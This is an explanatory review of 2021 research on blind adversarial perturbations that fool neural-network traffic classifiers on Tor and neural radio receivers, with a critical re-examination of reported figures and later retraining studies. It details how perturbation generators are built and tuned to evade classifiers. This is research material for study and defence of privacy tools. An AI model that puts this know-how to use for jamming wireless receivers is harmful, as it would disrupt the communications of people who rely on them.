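# Houmansadr, Nasr and Bahramali's blind adversarial perturbations against traffic analysis and wireless systems

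## Traffic patterns, learned receivers and adversarial examples

A blind adversarial perturbation is a small change to a neural network's input, chosen to make the network give a wrong answer and computed before the input exists. Amir Houmansadr, Milad Nasr and Alireza Bahramali, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, developed the technique for internet traffic passing through the anonymity network Tor and for radio signals sent to a receiver. In both settings, the input arrives piece by piece and nobody can inspect it in advance.

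Houmansadr, Nasr and Bahramali published two papers on blind adversarial perturbations in 2021. In *Defeating DNN-Based Traffic Analysis Systems in Real-Time With Blind Adversarial Perturbations*, presented at USENIX Security in August, Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2021) claimed to be the first to defeat neural-network traffic classifiers by perturbing live traffic. They reported that, with 10% extra bandwidth, the perturbations cut the accuracy of website-identification networks by 90%. They also reported that the share of genuine matches found by a network that links the two ends of a Tor connection fell from 0.9 to 0.3. An earlier version, *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2020), gave 0.2 instead of 0.3.

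The second paper, *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues, 2021), appeared at the CCS security conference in November. Bahramali and Nasr's co-authors included Dennis Goeckel and Don Towsley. They present it as the first comprehensive study of adversarial examples against wireless systems built on neural networks. They claim that their perturbations require no knowledge of the signal, pass for natural noise and resist removal. Their evidence comes mainly from simulation, and they leave tests on actual radios to future work.

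### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption scrambles the contents of a packet, the unit in which the internet moves data, but does little to change its outward appearance. Anyone on the path can still see when a packet passed, how long it was and which way it was going. In a draft of the current version of TLS, the standard for encrypting web traffic, the standards body IETF (2024) wrote that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits", though either end may add padding. That draft became the standard in July 2026, as Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026). Padding uses bandwidth, and holding packets back to hide their timing adds delay.

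Traffic analysis is the inference of sensitive information from these patterns. It uses lists of numbers that describe each connection, or "flow". One list might give the packet directions at the start of a page load as +1, −1, −1, +1, where +1 marks a packet leaving the user and −1 a packet arriving. Other lists can hold the gaps between packets in milliseconds and the packet sizes in bytes. A page with one large photograph and a page with forty small icons produce different lists, so an observer who has recorded both pages beforehand can compare a new flow with those recordings to infer which page the user loaded.

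Traffic analysis has uses well beyond web browsing. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how to classify the topic of a chatbot prompt from the sizes and timings of the encrypted packets that carry the reply. Investigators also use traffic analysis to trace intruders who hide behind a chain of intermediate computers. Neural networks suit the task because they can learn which patterns matter directly from packet sizes and timings, and they far outperform the older statistical methods.

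### Tor's relays and the eavesdropper's position

Tor hides who is talking to whom by passing traffic through several servers, called relays. According to the Tor Project's *A short introduction to Tor*, the user's software picks a path of typically three relays and agrees a separate set of encryption keys with each. It wraps every message in layers of encryption, and each relay strips one layer and forwards the rest. A relay can identify only its immediate neighbours on the path, so the first relay, the guard, has the user's address but not the destination, and the reverse is true of the last relay, the exit.

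Tor sends data in fixed-length cells, which hides the size of an individual message but leaves the number of cells, their timing and their direction visible. Because Tor has to be fast enough for browsing and chat, its relays can't delay traffic for long. A burst that enters the network therefore comes out shortly afterwards with much the same timing pattern.

Some users enter Tor through a bridge, a relay that Tor leaves out of its public directory to make it harder for censors to block. They can disguise their traffic to the bridge with an extension program called a pluggable transport. Nasr and colleagues built their tool as a pluggable transport.

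An eavesdropper at the user's end, such as the internet provider, the guard or a network in between, can see who the user is but has to guess the destination from the pattern of packets. This is called website fingerprinting. An eavesdropper who sees both ends can instead match traffic entering Tor with traffic leaving it, which is called flow correlation. A message on Tor's mailing list, *de-anonymization by correlating circuit changes*, lists several ways to see both ends: watching from the user's provider and the destination server, watching from networks or exchange points on each side, or owning the first and last relays, regardless of who runs the middle ones. The Tor Project's *How Tor uses entry guards to protect users from correlation attacks* states that Tor fails against someone who can see both ends, as does every practical low-latency design so far.

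Tor can make it unlikely that an eavesdropper sees both ends of a connection. In *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol*, Perry (2023) recalls the original estimate that an eavesdropper who watches a fraction c/n of the network's entry and exit capacity sees both ends of only (c/n)² of the traffic, if users pick the two ends at random. An eavesdropper watching a tenth of the capacity would therefore see both ends of one connection in a hundred. The estimate depends on the assumption that an eavesdropper who sees both ends always matches them correctly. Perry argues that this is wrong in practice, because the error rate depends on how many similar flows there are to confuse.

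Perry's arithmetic on website fingerprinting is a reason for caution about every accuracy figure in this field. Suppose 100 of one million page visits go to the site of interest. A classifier that catches 90% of them finds 90. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other visits, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only 8.3% of its alerts are correct. Experiments with a small, fixed list of sites leave this problem out, which is one reason Perry advises reading the whole literature sceptically. When a perturbation halves a classifier's laboratory accuracy, the original figure may already have overstated how well the classifier would work in practice.

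### Neural networks in radio receivers

A radio transmitter encodes bits as changes in a wave, using a scheme called a modulation. The receiver samples the incoming wave as pairs of numbers and must recover the bits from them despite the noise and distortion added by the channel. Engineers traditionally derive each step from a mathematical model of the channel. Real channels and hardware fit such models only approximately, so researchers have begun to replace one step or the whole chain with a trained neural network. The network takes the samples as input and outputs the recovered bits or the name of the modulation. Bahramali and colleagues attack networks for three such tasks: decoding in a system whose transmitter and receiver train together, recognising a modulation, and recovering data sent by OFDM, the scheme used in 4G and Wi-Fi. An outsider can alter the input to any of these networks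 because radio waves add up at the antenna. If the transmitter sends x, the channel adds noise n and the outsider transmits δ, the network's input is x + n + δ.

### Perturber and operator

Both papers call the party that adds the perturbation the "adversary", which is confusing because in the Tor cases that party is on the user's side. Nasr and colleagues note this in a footnote. Clearer terms are "perturber" for the party that adds the perturbation and "classifier's operator" for the party that runs the neural network.

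| Case | Perturber | Classifier's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Flow correlation on Tor | Tor relays, or the user's software and a bridge | An eavesdropper with a view of both ends |
| Website fingerprinting on Tor | The user's software and a bridge | An eavesdropper between the two |
| Radio | A hostile transmitter within range | The legitimate receiver |

The labels are not moral judgments, since the same perturbation protects an intruder if the operator is an investigator tracing a break-in. The protection also assumes an honest bridge, because the user's software and the bridge share the perturbation in advance, which the table does not show.

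### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The standard illustrations are altered photographs that look the same to a person but get a different label from the network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way to make them. Training a network means adjusting its internal weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. Their fast gradient sign method leaves the weights alone and moves the input x so as to raise the loss:

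δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y))

Here f(x) is the network's answer and y is the correct one. The gradient ∇ₓ shows whether the loss rises or falls as each number in the input increases, and how fast. The method uses only the sign of the gradient and changes every number by the same small amount ε.

For example, a classifier might compute the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ and answer "A" if the score is positive and "B" otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.6) scores 0.4, so the classifier answers A. If A is correct, the gradient of the usual loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), at this point is about (−0.80, +0.40), and its signs are (−1, +1). Setting ε to 0.2 gives δ = (−0.2, +0.2). The new input, (0.3, 0.8), scores −0.2, so the answer changes to B. A change of the same size in another direction, (+0.2, +0.2), would have raised the score to 0.6 and left the answer unchanged.

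The score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight (0.2 × 2 × 1.5). Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this product. Real inputs have thousands of numbers. With 5,000 numbers and the same average weight, an ε of 0.00008 would change the score by the same amount, because all the small changes move it in the same direction. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

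In their tests on handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, one kind of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Adversarial training, in which the operator retrains a network on perturbed examples with their correct labels, reduced that to 17.9%. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. The formula works for a perturber whether or not that explanation is correct.

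The formula requires the gradient, which the perturber can compute only with the network's structure and weights (the white-box setting). Without them (the black-box setting), the perturber usually trains a substitute network for the same task, computes perturbations against it and hopes that they transfer to the original. They often do; Goodfellow and colleagues note that networks with different designs and training data frequently misclassify the same adversarial example. Both 2021 papers start from the white-box setting and then test transfer. Even their black-box perturber needs sample data resembling what the operator trained on, which for website fingerprinting means visiting the sites and recording the traffic.

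### One perturbation for many inputs

The gradient depends on x, so the fast gradient sign method produces a new perturbation for each input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether adding the same vector v to every image could fool a network on most of them. They required v to stay below a size limit and to change the network's label for at least a chosen share of images.

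Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition to v that would change it, adds it, and shrinks the result to fit the size limit if necessary. It repeats the pass until v changes the labels of enough samples. On six image networks, vectors that altered no pixel by more than 10, on a scale where images typically peak near 250, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of images not used to compute them. The vectors also worked on networks they weren't computed for, and the one for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of the other five.

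Fine-tuning one network on images carrying such perturbations helped only modestly. A newly computed vector still fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%. But a perturber who keeps using the same vector is more vulnerable than that figure suggests, because an operator who discovers the vector can subtract it or train against it specifically. Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr therefore train a perturbation generator, a small network that turns a random number into a new perturbation each time.

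### Why live traffic is harder than images

Someone perturbing a live connection can see only the packets that have already arrived, whereas someone attacking an image classifier has the whole image before changing a pixel. The website-fingerprinting networks in these experiments take in up to 5,000 packets at once, so an exact gradient for the first packet depends on thousands that haven't been sent yet. Storing the traffic until the pattern is complete would make the connection useless. Nasr and colleagues reject two earlier defences, Mockingbird and a method for disguising video streams, because both need the flow's pattern in advance. A radio attacker has the same difficulty with symbols that the transmitter hasn't sent yet.

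"Blind" means only that the perturber does not know the particular connection. The perturber can study recorded flows beforehand, and may need to measure how much packet delays normally vary and to learn the format of Tor's packets.

The other difficulty is that traffic features constrain one another, whereas an attacker can change each pixel of an image independently. A perturber can delay a packet but cannot send it before it arrives, and the gap between two packets cannot be negative. It can pad packets up to the protocol's maximum size, but removing one would break the application. Directions are either +1 or −1, so changing one by 0.1, as the fast gradient sign method would, gives a value that no packet can have. The perturber can change the sequence of directions only by inserting dummy packets, and each insertion shifts every later packet back one position. For example, inserting a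 +1 in second place turns +1, −1, −1, +1 into +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, which also changes the fourth entry from +1 to −1.

Radio perturbations are also constrained, chiefly by a limit on their power, since a strong signal would reveal the attacker. In both papers, a remapping function enforces such constraints by adjusting the generator's output into a perturbation that the network or radio channel could carry. The generator trains with this adjustment in place, so it learns perturbations that still work after being adjusted.

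## Flow correlation on Tor: changing packet timings and sizes

### The target: DeepCorr

Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2018) built *DeepCorr*, a flow-correlation system that far outperformed its predecessors, three years before they published a way to defeat flow correlation. *DeepCorr* uses a neural network to judge whether a flow entering Tor and a flow leaving it belong to the same connection. The researchers browsed 50,000 popular websites over the live Tor network and recorded each connection at both ends, then used half the recordings for training and half for testing.

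DeepCorr's input is a table with eight rows. It holds the gaps between packets and the packet sizes for each of the two flows, with separate rows for traffic to and from the user. In most tests, each row covers the first 300 packets. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the eavesdropper declares a match if it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the true-positive rate (the share of genuine matches found) but also the false-positive rate (the share of unrelated pairs declared matches). A true-positive rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

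At a false-positive rate of 10⁻³, where one unrelated pair in a thousand is wrongly matched, DeepCorr found about 80% of the genuine matches, while older statistical methods found less than 5%. In the better-known comparison, DeepCorr was 96% accurate and RAPTOR, a statistical method from 2015, was 4% accurate. That test used 900 packets per flow and paired each flow with its single best match. RAPTOR needs much longer recordings, and it reached 95% with 100 megabytes from each flow.

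A false-positive rate of 10⁻³ is high when there are many flows to compare. The 25,000 test connections form about 625 million unrelated pairs, so DeepCorr would have produced about 625,000 false matches and 20,000 correct ones.

In the 2018 paper, Nasr and colleagues also looked for countermeasures, and tested an optional mode of the pluggable transport obfs4 that disguises packet timings. DeepCorr found only about 10% of matches in that mode at a false-positive rate of 10⁻³, compared with about 50% in the ordinary mode at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. But they had trained DeepCorr on only 400 flows for these tests, and they expected a real eavesdropper to do better. They left the design of a disguise with low enough overhead for Tor to future work.

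### From one vector to a generator

The fast gradient sign method raises a network's loss on one known input. A blind perturber can instead look for a single vector δ that raises the loss across many recorded flows:

maximise over δ: Σₓ loss(f(x + δ), f(x))

The sum runs over the recorded flows x, and f is the target network. The loss compares the network's outputs for the perturbed and original flows, so the perturber doesn't need to know the correct outputs. No formula gives the best δ for a deep network, so the perturber improves δ in small steps along the gradient.

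This produces a single universal perturbation. To get a new one for each random number z, Nasr and colleagues instead adjust the weights of a perturbation generator G:

maximise over G: E_z [ Σₓ loss(f(x + G(z)), f(x)) ]

E_z is the average over values of z drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Houmansadr, Nasr and Bahramali produced 5,000 perturbations for DeepCorr to check that the generator doesn't repeat itself. The perturbation vectors were far apart but had similar effects on DeepCorr's true-positive rate.

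The full objective adds the remapping function M and a regulariser R, which scores the perturbation itself, for example on how natural it looks:

maximise over G: E_z [ Σₓ loss(f(M(x, G(z))), f(x)) + R(G(z)) ]

Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of recorded flows and draw a random z.
2. Compute G(z) and apply it to the flows through M.
3. Feed the results to the target network and compute the loss and R.
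4. Change the weights of G slightly to improve the objective, leaving the target network's weights alone.

The generator has one hidden layer of 500 units and takes about five hours to train on one graphics processor.

The same method can push the network towards a particular wrong answer t by minimising loss(…, t) instead of maximising loss(…, f(x)). The printed pseudocode, Algorithm 1, appears to swap these two cases, using t when the perturber has no target answer and ignoring t when it has one. The 2020 version contains the same apparent slip. The pseudocode also treats R as a penalty, which fits the way the authors train it, whereas the plus sign in the objective makes R a bonus.

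### Keeping timings and sizes plausible

For timing, the generator outputs a change to each gap between packets. The remapping function limits the mean change to µ and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, to σ. If the generator's output has mean m and standard deviation s, the new gaps are:

x + (G(z) − c) · min(s, σ) / s

Here c is the amount by which m lies outside the range from −µ to µ, or zero if it lies inside. Suppose the generator proposes changes of 20, 100, 20 and 100 milliseconds, which have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 40. With µ = 0 and σ = 10, the function subtracts 60 from each and divides the results by 4, giving −10, +10, −10 and +10.

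Small changes could still look unnatural, so the authors also train a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the generator's output from random samples of a Laplace distribution. This distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than the bell curve. In each round, the discriminator learns to output 1 for generated perturbations and 0 for Laplace samples. The generator then learns to fool DeepCorr while keeping the discriminator's output low. The wireless paper uses the same method with a bell curve.

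The evidence for choosing a Laplace distribution is weak. In the 2021 paper, Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr state that natural network jitter, the random variation in packet delays, follows this distribution, and they cite the DeepCorr paper. But in the DeepCorr paper, Nasr and colleagues used Laplace jitter only to simulate connections outside Tor, and described that noise as much simpler than Tor's. A perturbation that passes the discriminator resembles Laplace noise, but it may not resemble the jitter an eavesdropper would see on Tor.

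Sizes are simpler, because the perturber can only add padding. The generator gives each packet a score, and the remapping function pads the highest-scoring packets first, up to a limit per packet and a limit for the whole flow. Suppose the scores correspond to 700, 100, 1,200 and 300 extra bytes, with limits of 1,000 per packet and 1,500 in total. The third packet gets 1,000 bytes, the first gets the remaining 500, and the others get none. Sorting and rounding have no useful gradient, so the authors compute the gradient with respect to the padded sizes and pass it to the generator as if the remapping step were not there.

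### How a change to delays can average zero

Most of the experiments set µ to zero, so some gaps must shrink. This is puzzling, because a relay can only delay packets.

A relay can shrink the gap between two packets by holding the earlier one longer. Holding one packet for 30 milliseconds and the next for 20 brings them 10 milliseconds closer together. The changes accumulate, so each packet's total delay is the first packet's delay plus all the gap changes since. This total cannot be negative, and the perturber could keep it from becoming so by holding the first packet long enough. For 300 independent changes with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the first packet would typically need a delay of about half a second.

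Nasr and colleagues don't mention such a hold or otherwise explain how their software turned negative values into delays. They require gaps to be non-negative and say that the software changes timings by delaying packets. But their histogram of perturbations with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds extends well below zero, and the timing formula has no step to stop a short gap from becoming negative. Although they say they used working software in the evaluation, it is unclear whether a relay could have produced every perturbed flow in the zero-mean tests.

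A positive mean avoids some of this difficulty but slows the connection. If each gap grows by 20 milliseconds on average, the 300th packet leaves about six seconds late. The paper describes its timing changes as on the order of milliseconds, which is true of a single gap but not of the accumulated delay.

### Results against DeepCorr

For these tests, the authors trained DeepCorr on 7,000 flows and tested it on 500. The paper gives three different results for timing perturbations with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds:

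| Part of the paper | True-positive rate | Mean change | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 0.9 to 0.3 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Timing experiments | 95% to 55% | 0 | Not stated in the text |
| Retraining experiments | 79% to 21% | 0 | 10⁻⁴ |

A stricter threshold could explain why the last row starts lower. The introduction's figures match neither of the other rows. In the 2020 version, Nasr and colleagues gave 96% to 40% for the timing experiments but the same 79% to 21% for the retraining experiments.

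The drop from 79% to 21% is the most informative result because it is reported with all its settings. Among 500 test connections, genuine matches would fall from 395 to 105, while false matches would stay at about 25. At the same false-positive rate, a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds lowered the true-positive rate only to 63%, and 100 milliseconds lowered it to 13%.

Some of this effect comes from adding any noise at all. At a false-positive rate of 10⁻³, plain Laplace noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds cut the true-positive rate from 0.88 to 0.78. With the same mean and standard deviation, the generator cut it to 0.68, or to 0.71 when it also had to satisfy the discriminator. Random noise achieved half of the generator's effect without the discriminator and more than half of its effect with the discriminator. The authors report no random-noise result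 at 50 milliseconds, so it is impossible to tell how much of their largest drops came from learning.

Padding packets had less effect than changing their timing, which suggests that DeepCorr relies mainly on timing. Changing both timing and sizes worked better. With 20 injected dummy packets, the true-positive rate fell from 95% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 10⁻³, compared with 78% for timing changes alone. The unperturbed rate of 95% conflicts with the 0.88 in the noise comparison at the same false-positive rate. The 2020 version has 88% in both places, so the authors may have updated one passage and not the other.

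### Perturbing without access to DeepCorr

All these results are for the white-box setting. For the black-box test, the authors used a substitute based on AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and trained it on the same data as DeepCorr.

They measured success by transferability. Among the inputs that both networks classified correctly before the perturbation, this is the number that DeepCorr misclassified afterwards divided by the number that the substitute misclassified. If the substitute misclassified 500 of these inputs and DeepCorr misclassified 230, transferability would be 46%.

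When the timing changes had a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds and the false-positive rate was 10⁻⁴, transferability was 46% for a mean change of zero, 76% for 20 milliseconds and 89% for 50 milliseconds. The higher figures come from perturbations that can delay a long flow by many seconds. For size perturbations, transferability ranged from 75% to 90%, even though padding is the weaker method. A high ratio shows that DeepCorr and the substitute share weaknesses, but it can't be used to judge how well a black-box perturber would protect users without knowing how many errors the substitute made.

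### Retraining DeepCorr

An eavesdropper who knows about the perturbations can respond with adversarial training. The authors tested a version designed for this purpose, in which the operator has the perturber's objective and its parameters. The operator trains DeepCorr for one pass through the data, generates perturbations against it in every targeted and untargeted variant, and adds the perturbed flows to the training data. The paper gives these true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴, where DeepCorr's unperturbed rate was 79%:

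| Standard deviation | Perturbed, no retraining | Standard adversarial training | The authors' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 63% | 70% | 74% |
| 50 ms | 21% | 25% | 32% |
| 100 ms | 13% | 18% | 23% |

Retraining recovered about two thirds of the loss when timing changes were set at 10 milliseconds, but only about a fifth at 50. The authors' version of retraining also increased training time by orders of magnitude. Two other defences borrowed from image recognition made almost no difference.

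These figures favour the perturber, but they come from the people who invented the perturbations and cover one network and one small dataset. An eavesdropper with more flows or a different kind of network might recover more.

### Later flow-correlation systems

DeepCorr feeds each pair of flows through one network, which gives one score for the whole flow. DeepCoFFEA, a newer system from 2022, cuts each flow into 11 overlapping time windows and converts each window into a short list of numbers, designed so that matching windows get similar lists. It declares a match when enough windows agree, so a perturbation might have to disrupt many windows at once.

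Wu, Divakaran and colleagues (2025) built *RECTor*, which learns which parts of a flow to rely on so that it can cope with missing packets. They list the 2021 perturbations among the possible defences but leave tests to future work. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InstantCoFFEA*, sped up DeepCoFFEA's search for matches and gave more weight to the closest candidates, but tested no defences. Other researchers have tested different protections. *DeTorrent* (2023) covers several defences against DeepCoFFEA, and *MUFFLER* (2025) proposes shuffling and splitting connections. There appears to be no published retest of the 2021 timing and size perturbations on any newer flow-correlation system.

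The newer work also shows how far the 2021 tests were from a realistic attack. Hong and colleagues simulated an eavesdropper who runs relays with about 1% of Tor's bandwidth. In ten minutes, this eavesdropper would see 13,889 flows entering Tor and 36,300 leaving it, which form about 504 million possible pairs. Only 352 of those pairs would be genuine. If DeepCorr kept its 2021 rates in that setting, it would find about 278 of the genuine pairs without perturbation and 74 with it. In both cases it would also report about 50,000 false matches, so its results would be almost useless even without perturbation.

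InstantCoFFEA performs much better at this scale. At a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁸, which implies only about five false matches, it found 98 of the 352 genuine ones. That makes it a more serious threat to Tor users than DeepCorr, so it would be a more useful test of the perturbations.

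## Website fingerprinting on Tor: inserting dummy packets, and what retrained classifiers recovered

### Two networks that read packet directions

A website-fingerprinting network has to recognise a site from a single flow, whereas DeepCorr compares two. In *Deep Fingerprinting*, Sirinam and Juarez (2018) used a network that reads only the directions of the first 5,000 packets. They recorded 1,000 visits to each of 95 popular sites, and the network identified the correct site in 98.3% of test visits. The test was "closed-world", meaning that the user visits only sites the eavesdropper has trained on.

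Var-CNN, a slightly later system, combines one network for packet directions, one for the gaps between packets and one for seven summary statistics. Nasr and colleagues tested their perturbations on both Deep Fingerprinting and Var-CNN, using recordings of 900 sites for Var-CNN. They converted the original code to different software, and before any perturbation their copy of Deep Fingerprinting was 92% accurate and their copy of Var-CNN 93%.

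### Choosing where the dummy packets go

To place dummy packets, the generator outputs one number for each position in the flow, and the remapping function picks the positions with the largest absolute values. The number's sign sets the dummy's direction, with positive for a packet leaving the user and negative for one arriving.

Suppose the flow is +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the generator outputs 0.1, −0.9, 0.3, 0.7, −0.2, and the perturber may add two packets. The largest numbers are −0.9 and 0.7, so a −1 goes into slot 2 and a +1 into slot 4. The real packets move back to make room:

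| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |
| After | +1 | −1 (dummy) | −1 | +1 (dummy) | −1 | +1 | −1 |

These two insertions would have no effect on a network that read only the first five packets, because they leave the first five directions unchanged. Training steers the generator towards positions where the shifts raise the network's loss. As with padding, the gradient at each position goes straight to the generator.

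### BLANKET

Nasr and colleagues call their pluggable transport BLANKET. Each installation trains its own generator once. At the start of a session, the client uses the generator to produce a set of perturbations and shares them with the bridge, along with encryption keys. In the first version, the client shares these outside Tor, for example by email.

During the session, the sender delays, pads and inserts packets according to the shared perturbations. It encrypts everything, so an eavesdropper can't tell a dummy packet from a real one by its contents. The receiver can identify the dummies and removes them before passing the traffic on.

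Houmansadr, Nasr and Bahramali write that the client and the bridge both have the exact index of every dummy packet, but they don't explain how the two ends keep their slot counts aligned. Slot numbers count packets in both directions, and some packets are always in transit, so the two counts can briefly differ.

### Results against classifiers that had not retrained

This table shows the share of visits that each network misclassified when it used only packet directions:

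| Dummy packets | Extra bandwidth | Deep Fingerprinting | Var-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8% | 7% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 49.6% | 80.3% |
| 500 | 11.1% | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| 1,000 | 25.0% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 66.7% | 97.7% | 99.0% |

The bandwidth figures assume a page load that fills all 5,000 slots. With 500 dummies, 4,500 slots remain for real packets, so the overhead is 500/4,500, or 11.1%. For 20 dummies the paper reports 0.04%, apparently a misplaced decimal point for 0.4%. The overhead is higher for shorter pages, and 500 dummies would add 50% to a page of 1,000 packets.

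Inserting 500 dummy packets reduces Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy from 92% to about 8%, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim of a 90% reduction. The results for fewer packets are less certain, because the table implies accuracies of about 76% with 20 packets and 50% with 100, while the figures given in the retraining experiments are 60% and 28%.

Protection also varied widely between sites, which the averages don't show. Nasr and colleagues trained some generators to each protect visits to a single site. With 500 dummy packets, Deep Fingerprinting misclassified every visit to the easiest sites to protect but only 4% of visits to the hardest.

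Timing changes also worked against Var-CNN. Changes with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds made it misclassify 96.0% of visits, or 89.2% when they also had to resemble natural jitter. With a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, the figures were 37.7% and 22.0%. As with DeepCorr, it is unclear whether working software could produce all of these zero-mean changes.

In the black-box test, Houmansadr, Nasr and Bahramali computed perturbations against Deep Fingerprinting and applied them to an older network by Rimmer and colleagues. Transferability was 31% with 100 dummy packets, 86% with 500 and 97% with 1,000. These figures are ratios, and the older network's error rates were lower. If Deep Fingerprinting's error rate on these flows was close to its overall rate, the older network misclassified roughly 14% of them with 100 dummies and 78% with 500. A black-box perturber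 would therefore need several hundred dummies per page.

### The comparison with older defences

In their 2021 paper, Nasr and colleagues claim that their method far outperforms two earlier defences. WTF-PAD sends dummy packets during unusually long gaps in the traffic. Walkie-Talkie makes the browser and the site take turns sending, then pads the traffic of two sites until their sequences of packet directions match. According to the paper, WTF-PAD cuts Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy to 3% with 64% extra bandwidth, Walkie-Talkie cuts it to 5% with 31%, and the new method cuts it to 1% with 25%.

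The figures for the older defences don't match the study that Houmansadr, Nasr and Bahramali cite. Sirinam and Juarez reported that Deep Fingerprinting was 90.7% accurate against WTF-PAD and 49.7% accurate against Walkie-Talkie, with the same bandwidth overheads. The 49.7% is close to the 50% that an eavesdropper would get by guessing between two identical-looking sites. When they allowed the network two guesses, it was right 98.4% of the time.

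The most likely explanation for the mismatch is retraining. Sirinam and Juarez trained their network on defended traffic, as a real eavesdropper would, whereas the 3% and 5% look like the scores of a network trained only on ordinary traffic. The 2021 paper's figures for Var-CNN support this explanation. WTF-PAD lowers Var-CNN's accuracy only from 89.2% to 88.8%, and it would be strange for the same defence to sharply reduce one network's accuracy but barely affect another's.

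The comparison with Mockingbird has a similar flaw. Rahman, Imani and colleagues (2019) designed Mockingbird to alter a recorded flow until it resembles randomly chosen flows from other sites. Nasr and colleagues note that it cut Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy by 59.8%, compared with 91.8% for their method. But Rahman and colleagues measured the 59.8% against a classifier that had already been retrained on Mockingbird's output.

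Rahman and colleagues chose random targets because the more direct way of making adversarial flows that they tried first failed once the eavesdropper retrained. Two years before BLANKET, they warned that an eavesdropper could run the public defence software, record its output and train on it.

### Retraining on the defence's own output

Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr did test retraining, with much better results for the user than later researchers found. They reported these accuracies for Deep Fingerprinting, which started at 92%:

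| Dummy packets | No retraining | Standard adversarial training | The authors' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| 100 | 28% | 48% | 60% |
| 500 | 8% | 19% | 24% |

The standard version of retraining was a weak test because it flipped the directions of randomly chosen packets, so the network was never trained on the shifts that real insertions cause. The paper's own version used generated perturbations, but with 500 dummy packets it raised accuracy to only 24%.

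In *SoK* (2023), Mathews, Holland and colleagues re-evaluated nine defences, including this one, which they call BANP. They recorded 200 visits to each of 95 sites, spread over ten pages per site. Using the original code, they trained a generator against Var-CNN and confirmed that it fooled the network. They then trained a new classifier on the perturbed traffic, and it reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 95.1% on undefended traffic. Only one of the nine defences did worse.

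In this test, the perturbations added 20% to the total bandwidth and 411% to the total time, so visits took about five times as long. Some of the extra time came from dummies sent after the page had loaded, but Mathews and colleagues attribute much of it to delays on real packets. The 20% figure understates the bandwidth overhead for small pages. When they calculated the overhead separately for each visit, the mean was 370%.

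Mathews and colleagues attribute the failure to the order in which the two sides act. Someone who attacks an image classifier usually faces one that has finished training, but in website fingerprinting the eavesdropper owns the classifier and can retrain it after the defence is in use. The generator has to be public to protect many people, so the eavesdropper can get a copy. The eavesdropper can also store traffic and classify it months later with a better classifier, while the user can't change packets already sent.

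Their test assumes that the eavesdropper has the user's generator or a similar one. BLANKET trains a generator for each installation, so a user's generator might differ from the eavesdropper's. Mathews and colleagues did not test a classifier trained on one generator against traffic from a very different one, so it is unknown how much protection this would add.

### Robust Fingerprinting

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Subverting Website Fingerprinting Defenses with Robust Traffic Representation*, reached an even less favourable result. Their attack, Robust Fingerprinting, divides the first 80 seconds of a page load into 44-millisecond slots and counts the packets in each direction in each slot. A dummy packet adds one to a single count, whereas in a list of packet directions it would shift every later entry. A short delay often changes nothing, because the packet stays in the same slot.

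They tested two versions of the defence on the 95-site recordings that Nasr and colleagues had used for Deep Fingerprinting. "Blanket-I" only inserts packets and adds 85% to bandwidth. "Blanket-ID" also delays packets, adding 47% to bandwidth and 23% to loading time. Each attack trained on traffic that the defence had perturbed specifically to fool it:

| Attack | Undefended | Blanket-I | Blanket-ID |
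|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 98.40% | 97.94% | 98.00% |
| Var-CNN | 98.87% | 98.50% | 98.49% |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 98.83% | 98.57% | 98.62% |

Deep Fingerprinting recovered almost completely through retraining alone, so the counting method made little difference here. Counting helped more against other defences. Against Front, which adds random dummy packets mainly near the start of a page load, Deep Fingerprinting reached 77% and Robust Fingerprinting reached 93%.

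Retraining brought the same network to 24% in one study and 98% in another, a striking gap given that Blanket-I added far more dummy traffic. The order of moves could again explain it. Shen and colleagues trained the classifier last, on the output of a finished generator. Nasr and colleagues don't state whether they computed new perturbations against each retrained classifier. If they did, the user moved last in their test, which is unrealistic against an eavesdropper who can retrain at any time.

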